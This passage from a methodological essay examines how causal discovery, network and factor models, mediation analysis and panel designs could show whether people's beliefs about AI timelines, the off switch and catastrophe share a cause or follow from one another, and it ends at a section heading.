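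For the triangle of three beliefs, FCI puts a circle at both ends of every edge, which correctly leaves open whether the beliefs share a cause or are inferred from one another. To get a double-headed arrow, which indicates a shared cause, the data must include further variables that affect one belief and not the other.

Suppose that people who use AI coding tools at work expect advanced AI sooner, but don't doubt the off switch more than others do. If timelines influenced views of the switch, these people should doubt it more. Suppose also that training in industrial safety makes people doubt the switch without changing their timelines, and is unrelated to using coding tools. By the same reasoning, doubts about the switch don't influence timelines. If the two beliefs still correlate, they must have a common cause, and FCI draws the double-headed arrow. This inference requires variables that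 are each related to only one of the beliefs. Using coding tools may not qualify, because people who use them have probably also seen them ignore instructions, which could affect views of the switch directly.

Tetrad-based clustering instead looks for groups of questions that reflect the same unobserved variable. One such algorithm, FindOneFactorClusters, aims to find what *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) calls pure measurement models, in which each question reflects only one factor and no answer influences another. According to *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026), the algorithm starts with sets of three questions and keeps a set if it passes the tetrad test no matter which fourth question is added. It then merges the remaining sets into larger clusters and reports the largest ones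 that don't overlap.

The test must hold with any other question because a single set of four can mislead. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) points out that four questions can fit a one-factor model even when three measure one factor and the fourth measures another. Three questions about timelines and one about the switch would therefore pass even if the two beliefs were quite distinct, but two questions about each would fail. If the beliefs correlate at 0.6 and each question has a reliability of 0.7, multiplying the correlations for the three ways of pairing the questions gives 0.49, 0.18 and 0.18, whereas a one-factor model requires all three products to be equal.

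To correct for random error in survey answers, a researcher could ask three differently worded questions about each of four beliefs: timelines, AI's aims, the off switch and catastrophe. If the questions form four clusters, the researcher can work out how reliable each question is and calculate the correlations between the underlying beliefs without the random error. The researcher can then run the tetrad and partial correlation tests on those correlations. If all twelve questions fell into one cluster, that would suggest that people have one general attitude to AI risk and hardly distinguish the four beliefs, but it would not show where that attitude came from.

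### What survey data do to the tests

All these methods assume that effects don't cancel out. Short timelines might raise someone's catastrophe estimate because there is less time to prepare, and lower it because systems built soon would resemble ones engineers already understand. If the two effects are equally strong, timelines and catastrophe estimates don't correlate, and PC removes the line between them even though timelines affect the estimates in two ways.

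PC also assumes that influence never runs in a loop. Beliefs about AI could easily form one, since expecting a short timeline raises a person's estimate of catastrophe, and expecting catastrophe may then make arguments for short timelines more convincing. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, note that some algorithms allow such loops and that FCI extends to them, though the conclusions are weaker.

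Who responds to a survey can create a correlation between beliefs that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose 100 people are split equally among the four combinations of views on timing and the switch, so that the two beliefs are unrelated. If the 75 people with at least one worry all respond and nobody else does, half of the respondents who expect AI soon will doubt the switch, as will all of those who expect it late, which gives a correlation of −0.5. If mainly the very worried and the very dismissive respond, the correlation will be positive. Field's survey was emailed to 1,090 people, about 10% of whom responded, and Field acknowledges that an interest in AI safety may have influenced who did. Unlike PC, FCI can allow for some selection of this kind.

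Pooling people who reason differently can also make beliefs appear to share a cause when they don't. Suppose half of the sample reasons from timelines to the switch to catastrophe, and the other half from the switch to timelines to catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.6 at each link. Across the whole sample, timelines and the switch correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with catastrophe at 0.48. The partial correlation between timelines and catastrophe, controlling for the switch, is 0.27, and the other two partial correlations are also nonzero. The pooled data look as if a shared disposition produced all three beliefs, even though everyone in the sample inferred their catastrophe estimate from the cruxes.

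Sample size affects the results in an awkward way. To find a partial correlation r, given one other belief, the required number of people is roughly:

n = (2.8 / z)² + 4, where z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Detecting a partial correlation of 0.15 takes about 350 respondents at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, the test would miss it about two times out of three. The PC algorithm would then delete the line between the two beliefs, and a common cause could be mistaken for a chain of inferences.

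More respondents make the opposite error more likely, because in a large sample the test nearly always rejects the chain, even when the chain is right. Detecting the 0.09 that noise alone produces in a chain takes about 930 people for the same power, so a test on a sample the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 researchers, would almost certainly detect it. Zhu and colleagues also report simulations in which PC's arrows became less accurate once the sample reached 400, apparently because PC kept more false lines. The researchers who ran the simulations recommended a stricter significance level for larger samples.

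### Causal discovery on AI surveys

Nobody appears to have published a causal discovery analysis of AI risk cruxes that puts timelines, control and catastrophe estimates in the same model. The nearest work concerns public attitudes to AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. One question was whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, which is close to a crux about control.

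Their method fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which each variable depends directly only on those that point to it. It searches for the diagram that best balances fit against complexity, rather than testing independence pair by pair. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results. They also fixed part of the variables' order in advance. Demographic and political variables came first, then exposure to AI, and opinions about AI could not influence either.

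In the resulting network, an arrow runs from the belief that AI will make everyday life easier to the fear that it will become uncontrollable. In the model, 64% of those who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier had a strong fear of losing control, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. Another arrow runs from that fear to the view that EU regulation is too weak, and a third runs from that view to support for legal rules.

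The data would look much the same whether these beliefs form a chain of inference or enthusiasm for technology shapes both the hope for an easier life and the fear of losing control. The network doesn't allow for such a hidden cause. The fixed order also excludes some plausible influences, such as people losing interest in AI because they fear it. The reported percentages of variance don't show the direction of influence. For example, opinions on EU regulation account for 28.6% of the variance in the fear of losing control, even though the arrow points from the fear to the opinions. Cremaschi and colleagues caution that answers from a single moment limit causal conclusions, and that their imposed order can't establish which belief came first.

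In *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked directly for mixed populations. They analysed 4,788 Americans' answers to eight questions from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, on topics such as trust in AI, its personal benefits and its regulation. Their method sorted people into five groups, each with its own diagram. Opinions on regulation were closely connected in three of the groups but not in one of the two largest, and trust in AI was directly linked to different opinions in different groups.

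Using a separate diagram for each group predicted held-out answers better than using a single diagram for everyone, reducing the error by 25.8%. Most of that gain came from the grouping, because sorting people into five groups without any diagrams reduced the error by 22.2%. The individual arrows were also unstable. When Rafe and Das resampled respondents according to Pew's survey weights, only about 23% of the arrows found in either version appeared in both. They describe their diagrams as summaries of which answers depend on which, not as causal diagrams.

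## Belief networks and latent factor models

Because the arrows are the least reliable part of such diagrams, many psychologists who study attitudes leave them out. They draw a belief network, in which beliefs are nodes and a link joins any two that remain associated after allowing for all the others. An older method, the factor model, explains the correlations between answers by an unobserved variable, the latent factor. The obvious choice is to use a factor to represent a shared disposition and a network to represent beliefs that people infer from one another. But finding which model fits a survey better often doesn't establish how the beliefs arose, because a network can perfectly fit answers produced by a disposition, and a factor model can perfectly fit beliefs that influenced one another.

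### Three equations

The one-factor model treats each answer as an effect of the factor η plus something specific to that answer:

answer i = λi × η + εi

The loading λi is the strength of the factor's effect on answer i. The ε terms are independent of one another, so the answers correlate only because of the factor. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two different answers i and j is λi × λj.

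The Gaussian graphical model is a network for answers on a continuous scale. Each link is a partial correlation that allows for all the other answers at once. If Ω is the table of these partial correlations and Δ is a diagonal matrix that sets the scale of each answer, the covariances among the answers are:

Σ = Δ (I − Ω)⁻¹ Δ

A zero in Ω means that two beliefs have no direct link. They can still correlate, because the inverse adds up the associations along every route between them in the network.

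The Ising model is the network for yes-or-no beliefs. Physicists devised it to describe magnets, whose particles point up or down. A belief x is +1 if the person holds it and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole set of beliefs is:

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ τi xi + Σ ωij xi xj)

The threshold τi is the person's tendency to hold belief i, apart from the influence of the other beliefs. The second sum runs over all pairs of beliefs, and a positive weight ωij makes it more likely that the person holds both i and j or neither. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

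### The Causal Attitude Network

*Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) turns the Ising model into a theory of what an attitude is. In its Causal Attitude Network model, a person's attitude to snakes consists of their beliefs, feelings and behaviour towards snakes and the links between them, rather than being a hidden cause of those reactions. Some links are directly causal, as when the belief that snakes are dangerous makes a person afraid of them. Others come from a preference for consistency. Inconsistent combinations of reactions have higher "energy", which in the equation means that they are less probable.

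Dalege and colleagues object to factor models partly because these models assume that one reaction never influences another. They also object that, strictly read, a factor model treats its questions as interchangeable, so it counts any true difference between a person's answers as random error. If someone consistently expects powerful AI by 2030 but also trusts that it could be switched off, the model would treat the difference between those answers as error. The second objection has less force against the idea of a shared disposition, which only has to be one of several causes of each belief. A person's view of timelines could also depend on what she knows about chips.

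Their main example is a voter, Bob, who holds three favourable judgements of Barack Obama. The same numbers can be applied to Ines and her three cruxes. If each threshold is 0.3 and each weight is 0.5, she has a 79% chance of holding any one of the beliefs. Suppose evidence of slow progress then lowers the threshold for "AI comes soon" to −0.3. The chance that she holds that belief falls to 53%, compared with 35% if it had no links to the others, and the chance that she holds each of the other two falls to 65%. She is most likely to keep all three beliefs (44%), but she is more likely to give up all three (24%) than to give up the short timeline alone (11%). The chance that she keeps the short timeline is 62% in a tighter network with weights of 1, and 38% with weights of 0.1.

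Beliefs also differ in centrality, or how well connected they are, which can be measured in several ways. Degree adds up the strength of a belief's direct links, closeness also counts indirect links, and betweenness is how often the belief lies on the shortest route between two others. Using 2,257 Americans' answers from 1984, Dalege and colleagues found that, among reactions to Ronald Reagan, the judgement of whether he cared about people like oneself had the highest degree and closeness. They expected such a judgement to be hard to change, because the beliefs linked to it support it, but to have large effects on the rest of the network if it did change. If the same is true of AI risk beliefs, the most central crux would be the most valuable to settle but also the hardest.

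### Every factor has a twin

Take four answers with loadings of 0.7 on one factor, so that every pair correlates at 0.49. When all correlations are equal, the partial correlation between two of p answers, allowing for the rest, is:

r / [1 + (p − 2) × r]

With four answers, the partial correlation between any two is 0.49 / 1.98, or about 0.25. An analyst who fits a network will find six links of 0.25 and may conclude that each belief supports the other three. But as *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) points out, data from a single factor always give a fully connected network. This network reproduces the correlations exactly, so adding respondents could not help the analyst choose between the network and the factor model.

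For yes-or-no answers, the equivalence follows from an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used in the 1960s. If θ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of exp(aθ) is exp(a²/2). When all the weights in an Ising network equal ω, the pairwise terms add up to ω/2 times the square of the summed answers, minus a constant. Kac's identity replaces the exponential of that square with an average over θ. Once θ is fixed, each answer depends only on θ and its own threshold. This is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to explain a pupil's right and wrong answers by a single ability. For a sample of people like Ines, with weights of 0.5, in the equivalent latent factor model no belief affects any other, and each depends on θ with a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71.

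*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) adds a third equivalent model, in which the beliefs are unrelated and selection into the sample creates the correlations. People are more likely to be in the sample the closer their answers are to all yes or all no. In the example with Ines's numbers, suppose everyone who holds all three beliefs or none of them answers the survey, but only 13.5% of the others do. The respondents' answers will then have exactly the distribution that the network gives. Field's survey had a low response rate, so it may involve some selection of this kind.

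Networks with unequal weights also have equivalent factor models, but *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that these need several factors. Van Bork and colleagues (2021), who credit Marsman and colleagues with some of the proofs, argue in *Latent Variable Models and Networks* that most of these equivalent models are not serious rivals. A network of four beliefs with two links missing is equivalent to a model with three factors, whose loadings depend on one another in a complicated way that no theory of temperament would suggest. The network equivalent to a one-factor model of four beliefs has six links whose strengths all follow from four loadings, and it is hard to see why reasoning would produce that. Van Bork and colleagues therefore compare the simplest version of each idea, a one-factor model and a sparse network (one with many links missing), which are never equivalent.

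### A test and its limits

In a one-factor model, every partial correlation lies between zero and the ordinary correlation, so it can't be exactly zero, change sign or grow stronger. All three can happen in a sparse network. Van Bork and colleagues built their test on sign changes and stronger correlations, because a partial correlation in a sample is almost never exactly zero, even when the true one is.

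The analyst first calculates the share of pairs whose partial correlation is stronger than their ordinary correlation or has the opposite sign. The analyst then fits a network model and a factor model to the data, simulates 1,000 datasets from each, and sees which model produces the observed share more often. Van Bork and colleagues applied this test to 414 people's answers to nine questions about procrastination, which earlier researchers had explained with one factor. The observed share had a probability of 0.246 under the fitted network and 0.020 under the one-factor model. The network also did better than a model with a second factor for the reverse-worded questions.

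The test needs many questions and respondents. In simulations with ten variables, when a network generated the data, the test was right 43% of the time with 200 respondents, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000. When a single factor generated the data, it was right 80% to 90% of the time whatever the sample size. With five variables and data from a network, it was right only 61% of the time, even with 2,000 respondents. Van Bork and colleagues advise against using it on so few variables, so a survey of four cruxes would be too short.

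The test may also be less useful for AI risk beliefs. The simulated networks had both positive and negative links. If all the links are positive once high scores mean "worried", the true partial correlations in a network never change sign or exceed the ordinary ones, just as in a factor model. The test can then detect only chance variation around the missing links. Even if the network clearly fits better, the test has compared it with only one particular factor model. Van Bork and colleagues stress that some other factor model could have generated the data, and that the best-fitting model may still be entirely wrong.

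### What happens when one belief changes

Twins that no survey can separate make different predictions about interventions. Van Bork and colleagues use the example of insomnia in depression. If symptoms act on one another, sleeping pills should also improve a patient's concentration. If depression is a common cause of all the symptoms, they should not. The same reasoning applies to four AI beliefs if new evidence lengthens people's timelines by one standard deviation and keeps them there:

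| Model of four beliefs | Correlations | Partial correlations | Resulting fall in the other three worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, loadings of 0.7 | All 0.49 | All 0.25 | None |
| Its network twin | All 0.49 | All 0.25 | 0.49 each |
| Chain starting with timelines, neighbours correlated at 0.6 | 0.60, 0.36 or 0.22 | 0.44 to 0.51 for neighbours, otherwise 0 | 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22 |

The falls are in standard deviations. The network figures assume that linked beliefs influence each other and that the beliefs have had time to settle.

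In practice, an article about slow progress might also make its readers less gloomy in general. Even then, under the factor model the other beliefs should move in proportion to their loadings on the factor, whereas in a network they should move according to the strength of the paths that connect them to timelines. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt have used political belief networks in longitudinal experiments to predict where such changes would spread.

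In *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tested the other prediction, that central attitudes resist change. They ran one experiment with 890 American conservatives and two with liberals (1,305 and 1,293 people), measuring attitudes before and after a persuasive message. The messages used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. Nine of the twelve persuasion attempts worked. Central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones, regardless of which attitude the researchers targeted or how they measured the structure of the belief system.

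This counts against the idea that neighbouring beliefs hold a central one in place. We would expect it under a factor model, where a question is central only if it has a high loading, and the other answers don't support it. However, the experiments covered policy issues and left out party identity. The preprint *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) points out that party identity is often the most central element, so the experiments may have missed the beliefs that most resist change.

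### Whose network is it?

A network estimated from a survey describes differences between people. Suppose that each person has a usual level of worry about timelines and a usual level of worry about the off switch, and that monthly answers vary around those levels. Across people, the usual levels correlate at 0.7 and account for 70% of the variance in the answers, while the monthly variations in the two worries are unrelated. In a single survey, the two worries would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the estimated network would link them. Yet if Ines answered every month for years, her two series of answers would be uncorrelated. Partly for this reason, Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) stress the need for repeated measurements of individuals in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*. They regard factor and network models as complementary.

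Brandt has tried a more direct method, the conceptual similarity task. Participants imagine that they support one policy and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would then be to support another. Brandt says in an interview (Grossmann 2022, *How we connect our political beliefs*) that covering ten or eleven attitudes takes 70 to 100 ratings, and he calls the task boring. Each participant's ratings form a separate network. People tend to take similar positions on attitudes that they rate as connected, so the ratings have some relation to what they believe.

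Cassario and Brandt used this task in four studies of Americans. Attitudes to the two parties were the most central on average, as in networks estimated across people, but about a third of participants had a policy or a value at the centre, so a network for the whole sample would misdescribe them. Attitudes more central to a person's own network were also more stable over the following weeks, but results were mixed on whether people with denser networks had more stable attitudes. The centrality result fits the network theory better than the persuasion experiments do, but it is weaker evidence because attitudes can be both central and stable for some other reason, such as long familiarity. Cassario and Brandt acknowledge that they did not test the theory's causal assumptions.

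The ratings can't easily show whether people infer one belief from another or adopt the beliefs as a package. When Grossmann asked whether people are reporting a link between beliefs or just what they see in the world, Brandt said it was probably a mix of both. A high rating may therefore reflect only what Converse called knowing "what goes with what". Researchers studying AI cruxes would have to ask people for a reason as well as a rating.

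### Fitting both models to AI cruxes

Heninger's nine AI questions plus the catastrophe estimate would give ten variables, enough for van Bork and colleagues' test. Five hundred respondents would be a reasonable minimum. The analyst would code every answer so that a high score means more worry, and use ranks or logarithms for the skewed catastrophe estimates. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues warn in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* that the standard software for factor models is unsuitable for comparing them with networks.

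Researchers must also choose how to code the answers to yes-or-no questions. *Interpreting the Ising Model* (2021) notes that psychologists often use 0 and 1 rather than −1 and +1. The two versions can fit equally well, but their parameters mean different things. With −1 and +1, rejecting short timelines makes a person more likely to trust the switch, whereas with 0 and 1, only accepting a belief affects the others. Converting Ines's network from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1 changes her thresholds from 0.3 to −1.4, so a leaning towards each belief becomes a leaning against it, although the probabilities haven't changed.

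The data would favour one factor if a single set of loadings predicted the answers of people left out of the analysis at least as well as a sparse network did. Like equal products in the tetrad test, this result would support a common source but not identify it. Missing links in a network diagram are not enough to reject a single factor. If one factor produced ten answers, each with a loading of 0.7, every true partial correlation would be only 0.10, and an ordinary significance test on 500 people would miss about four in ten of them, making the network look sparse.

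Missing links between beliefs are evidence of inference when they recur in new samples and occur where one belief gives little reason for the other. Beliefs about AI's aims and the off switch should be linked, because the first is a reason for the second. We can infer little about AI's aims from when it arrives, so beliefs about those two might not be linked.

A negative link between two cruxes, as in a collider, would better distinguish inference from a shared cause. Suppose timelines and doubts about the switch correlate at 0.36, and each correlates at 0.7 with the catastrophe estimate because people infer the estimate from both. The partial correlation between the cruxes, controlling for the estimate, is then −0.25. A single factor can't produce this pattern, because the estimate would need a loading of 1.17, and loadings can't exceed 1. But if each question has a reliability of 0.7, the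 observed partial correlation rises to 0.02. Researchers would need several questions about each belief to recover the negative link, and an experiment that changed timelines would still be the better test.

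## Testing whether measured cognitive traits account for the cluster

A factor model can't identify the common source of people's AI risk beliefs, so a researcher who suspects a particular source, such as a taste for long theoretical arguments, has to measure it separately. If that trait causes two cruxes, they should correlate less among people who have it to the same degree. In the invented example of a hundred people, gloom explained the whole correlation between timelines and the off switch, but real traits seldom explain that much.

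### How strong the trait would have to be

The test uses the partial correlation again, this time controlling for the trait. Suppose short timelines and doubts about the switch correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.40 with a taste for long arguments. The correlation that remains is:

(0.50 − 0.40 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.34 / 0.84 = 0.40

A correlation of 0.40 between a trait and a belief about AI would be strong by the usual standards of psychology, but a trait that correlates at 0.40 with each of two cruxes explains only part of a 0.50 correlation between them. The trait contributes the product of its two correlations, which is 0.16. Controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of about 0.40, four-fifths of the original. To explain the whole correlation, the trait would need to correlate at about 0.71 with each crux.

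Noise in the trait measure makes the trait look less important than it is. If the measure has a reliability of 0.6, the trait's true contribution is 0.16 / 0.6, or 0.27, and the remaining correlation falls to about 0.32. The same calculation for weaker and stronger traits gives:

| Trait's observed correlation with each crux | Correlation left between the cruxes | Left after correcting for a trait reliability of 0.6 |
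|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Researchers who correct for noise in the trait should also correct for noise in the crux questions, which has the opposite effect. If those questions have a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation between the cruxes is 0.71, of which 0.54 remains after controlling for a trait in the third row.

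Several traits together could account for a correlation between cruxes that one trait can't. Three uncorrelated traits, each correlating at 0.40 with both cruxes, would contribute 0.48 of the 0.50 correlation. But cognitive traits tend to correlate with one another, so a second or third usually adds less than the first.

Controlling for the trait would shrink the correlation between the cruxes somewhat even if people inferred one crux from the other. If the cruxes correlate at 0.50, and the trait affects only timelines, from which people then infer whether the switch will work, a trait that correlates at 0.40 with timelines will correlate at 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 with doubts about the switch. Controlling for it reduces the correlation between the cruxes from 0.50 to 0.47. In this case, once we know someone's timeline, knowing the trait doesn't help predict their view of the switch, whereas it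 would if the trait caused both beliefs separately.

A large remainder doesn't rule out a shared disposition, because the researcher may have measured the wrong trait. A trait can also affect how closely people connect their beliefs. If people who enjoy thinking draw inferences that others don't bother with, timelines and the switch will correlate more strongly among them. To test for this, the researcher has to compare the correlation at high and low levels of the trait.

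### Measuring the trait independently

Psychologists can measure several traits that might account for the cluster. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. A typical test question asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (second, though many people say first). Need for cognition is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) notes that cognitive reflection tests measure performance, whereas need for cognition is a self-reported preference.

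Someone who has just given a carefully reasoned catastrophe estimate of 40% may want to describe herself as a person who enjoys hard problems, and it is easier to overstate that on a questionnaire than to get a puzzle right. Measuring the trait some weeks before asking the AI questions also keeps a passing mood from affecting both sets of answers, though a lasting response habit could still affect both.

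The trait questions should also have no AI content. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether apocalyptic thinking accounts for the cluster. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that research led by Matthew Billet found that belief in the end of the world is common across North America and influences how people interpret global threats. But a person who expects the world to end soon has already answered much of the catastrophe question. Controlling for that belief would remove part of the catastrophe estimate itself, making the trait seem to explain more than it does.

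A researcher could measure how much credit people give to long arguments by using arguments about unrelated subjects, such as why an ancient city was abandoned or whether a new canal would pay for itself. Participants would say how likely each step is, given the earlier ones, and then how likely the conclusion is. If someone gives each of four steps 80%, the conclusion should get at least 0.8⁴, or 41%. Ines might write 40%, while Tom might write 5% because in his experience long arguments usually go wrong somewhere. Each person's score would be the average gap, over ten such arguments, between the product of the steps and the probability they give the conclusion. A habit of writing high numbers would affect this score less than it would affect a single probability, since it raises both the steps and the conclusion.

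Existing scales vary in reliability. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.94 for an 18-item need for cognition scale and 0.85 for a 13-item scale of actively open-minded thinking. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports 0.70 for a seven-item cognitive reflection test. Correcting for noise in the need for cognition scale would barely change the remaining 0.40 in the worked example, while correcting for noise in the cognitive reflection test would lower it to 0.35. All three figures measure how consistently people answer the items on one occasion, so they don't capture any variation from month to month.

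The reflection test also correlated at 0.62 with intelligence, so if cognitive reflection accounted for part of the cluster, the researcher would also need an intelligence test to tell which of the two was responsible.

### From trait to crux to catastrophe estimate

A disposition and an inference can both be at work in the same person. Ines's taste for long arguments may have led her to expect AI soon, and she may then have inferred her catastrophe estimate from that timeline. Mediation analysis tries to measure such a route, in which a cause affects an outcome by changing something in between, called the mediator. The usual method fits two equations:

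crux = a × trait + e₁

estimate = c × trait + b × crux + e₂

The product a × b is the trait's effect on the estimate through the crux, and c is the rest of that effect. Suppose all the variables have a variance of 1, the trait correlates at 0.40 with both the crux and the estimate, and the crux and the estimate correlate at 0.50. Then a is 0.40, b is 0.34 / 0.84 = 0.40, and c is 0.24. A person one standard deviation higher on the trait gives an estimate 0.40 standard deviations higher, of which 0.16 seems to come through the crux.

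Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that researchers can identify the average mediation effect from data under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, levels of the initial cause (here, the trait) must be as good as random among people with the same characteristics from before the trait developed. Second, the mediator (here, the crux) must be as good as random among people who also have the same level of the trait. The product a × b is then a valid estimate if the relations are linear and the effect of the crux doesn't depend on the trait.

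An experiment can guarantee the first part by assigning a treatment at random, but researchers can't assign a temperament. The second part is even harder to defend. If Ines belongs to a reading group that gave her both a short timeline and a high estimate, b will be positive even though she inferred nothing. Controlling for membership in such groups is difficult because, as Imai, Keele and Tingley point out in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, the control variables must come before the treatment. A lasting trait comes before almost everything else an adult could report, including what she studied and whom she reads, and may have influenced all of it.

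No data can confirm the second part of the assumption, so Imai and his co-authors ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. They measure this with ρ, the correlation between e₁ and e₂, which is zero if the assumption holds and differs from zero if a hidden influence affects both the crux and the estimate. In the linear model, the mediation effect disappears when ρ equals the partial correlation between the crux and the estimate, controlling for the trait, which is 0.40 in the example. A hidden influence would then have to account for about 40% of the variance that the trait leaves unexplained in each belief. That is a lot for one reading group to explain, but perhaps not for a whole intellectual community.

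Imai and colleagues tried this on a trial that randomly offered job-search workshops to some of 1,801 unemployed workers. The workshops seemed to make people more confident about finding work and thereby reduce their depression, though only by 0.016 points on a five-point scale. That effect vanished at a ρ of −0.165 for people in the workshops and −0.245 for the others, and it stopped being statistically significant at −0.06 and −0.09. In another study, the effect held until ρ reached 0.48. No fixed threshold makes a result safe, but the comparison shows how easily a hidden influence could have produced the workshop result.

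Green, Ha and Bullock (2010), in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments*, argue that social scientists often underestimate how difficult mediation is to study. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) adds that even experiments can't remove some of the threats. Mediation estimates can be wrong simply because effects differ between people. Suppose that a taste for long arguments shortens timelines in half the population, but these people take their catastrophe estimates from a newsletter. The other half infer their catastrophe estimates from their timelines, but the trait doesn't affect their timelines. Each step has half its full strength on average, so multiplying the two averages suggests that a quarter of the full effect passes through timelines, when in fact none does for anyone. Separate experiments that measured each step perfectly would give the same wrong answer.

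### The same fit with the arrow reversed

The equations assume that people reason from the crux to the estimate. If the trait instead raised the estimate, and people then adjusted the crux to match, the mediation effect in the worked example would still be 0.16, because the trait correlates equally with both beliefs. The analysis therefore would not show which way people had reasoned.

Researchers sometimes fit a mediation model, refit it with the arrow between the mediator and the outcome reversed, and prefer the version with the larger indirect effect. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) shows why this fails. In its example, a cause X correlates at 0.10 with a mediator M and at 0.74 with an outcome Y, and M and Y correlate at 0.47. The true model runs from X through M to Y, and its indirect effect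 is 0.04. With the arrow between M and Y reversed, the indirect effect is 0.65. Both models reproduce the three correlations exactly, so choosing the larger effect would mean choosing the wrong model.

Those are two of six possible models. Each of the three pairs can have an arrow in either direction, which gives eight combinations, but two are ruled out because they form a loop. If a hidden cause can replace any arrow, the number of models rises to 25. If the researcher knows from other evidence that the trait came before both beliefs and that there are no hidden causes, only two models are left, one for forward inference and one for backward inference. A better measure of the trait can't distinguish them, so the researcher would have to follow beliefs over time or change one of them.

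### What studies of traits and AI attitudes have measured

Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress easily, is the trait most consistently linked to attitudes to AI. The American study *P(doom) versus AI optimism* linked neuroticism and loneliness to a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, and sociability and high self-esteem to a more positive one, according to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which neurotic people in both a British and an Arab group saw AI as less beneficial and more concerning. Competence with AI predicted positive views about as strongly as personality did. Sindermann, Yang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 367 people in Germany and 879 in China, and also found neuroticism among the traits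 that correlated with attitudes to AI.

Other traits have given less consistent results. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, although earlier research had linked introversion to more positive views of AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that risk aversion was roughly independent of people's aversion to pessimism about AI, which surprised the researchers. Some people suspect that sceptics are more conscientious and that concerned people are more open to experience.

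These results all concern how worried or enthusiastic people are. None of the studies appears to have tested whether a trait explains the correlation between timelines and beliefs about control. Neuroticism predicts worry, but that doesn't mean it explains this correlation. An anxious person has an obvious reason to fear losing control of AI, but no obvious reason to expect it by 2030. If neuroticism correlated at 0.30 with doubts about control and at zero with timelines, it would explain none of the correlation between them.

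Field's survey asked about beliefs closer to the cruxes, but it measured knowledge rather than a trait. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check unaided), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field also found a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with safety concepts and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. A variable that correlated at 0.23 with each of two beliefs would contribute only about 0.05 to the correlation between them. Familiarity may also result from worry, since people already concerned about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

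Some surveys have measured cognitive traits and AI worries in the same people. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* measures cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, and includes three statements about fear of AI and its consequences for humanity. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) surveyed 1,850 people with four need for cognition statements and questions about the benefits and risks of technology, including whether "we risk losing control over our lives".

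Such surveys usually combine several worries into one score and treat the correlation among them as a sign of a good scale. The three fear statements had a reliability of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.60 between them. A single trait would need to correlate at about 0.78 with each statement to account for that. With the answers to each statement, a researcher could check how much of the 0.60 remains after controlling for all three cognitive traits. This would not cover beliefs about timelines, because none of the three statements mentions them.

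## Following the same people over time

Even a survey that measured the right trait and asked about timelines would question each person only once. If Ines expects AI by 2030 and doubts the off switch, we couldn't tell from one survey which opinion changed first. A panel study interviews the same people several times, in rounds called waves. Because causes come before their effects, the order in which opinions change is evidence about whether one led to the other. If Ines's timeline shortens in March and her doubts about the switch grow in June, she may have inferred the doubts from the timeline.

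Many surveys that track opinion on AI are not panels. The AI Impacts survey, for example, is a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time. Suppose that between two such surveys the share of AI researchers who expect AI soon rises from 40% to 50%, and so does the share who doubt that an off switch would work. The same ten people in every hundred may have changed both beliefs, or ten may have changed one belief and ten others the other. It could also be that nobody changed their mind and the people who entered the field were more worried. Researchers need to know whose beliefs changed before they can ask whether one change led to the other.

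### A model that finds influence where there is none

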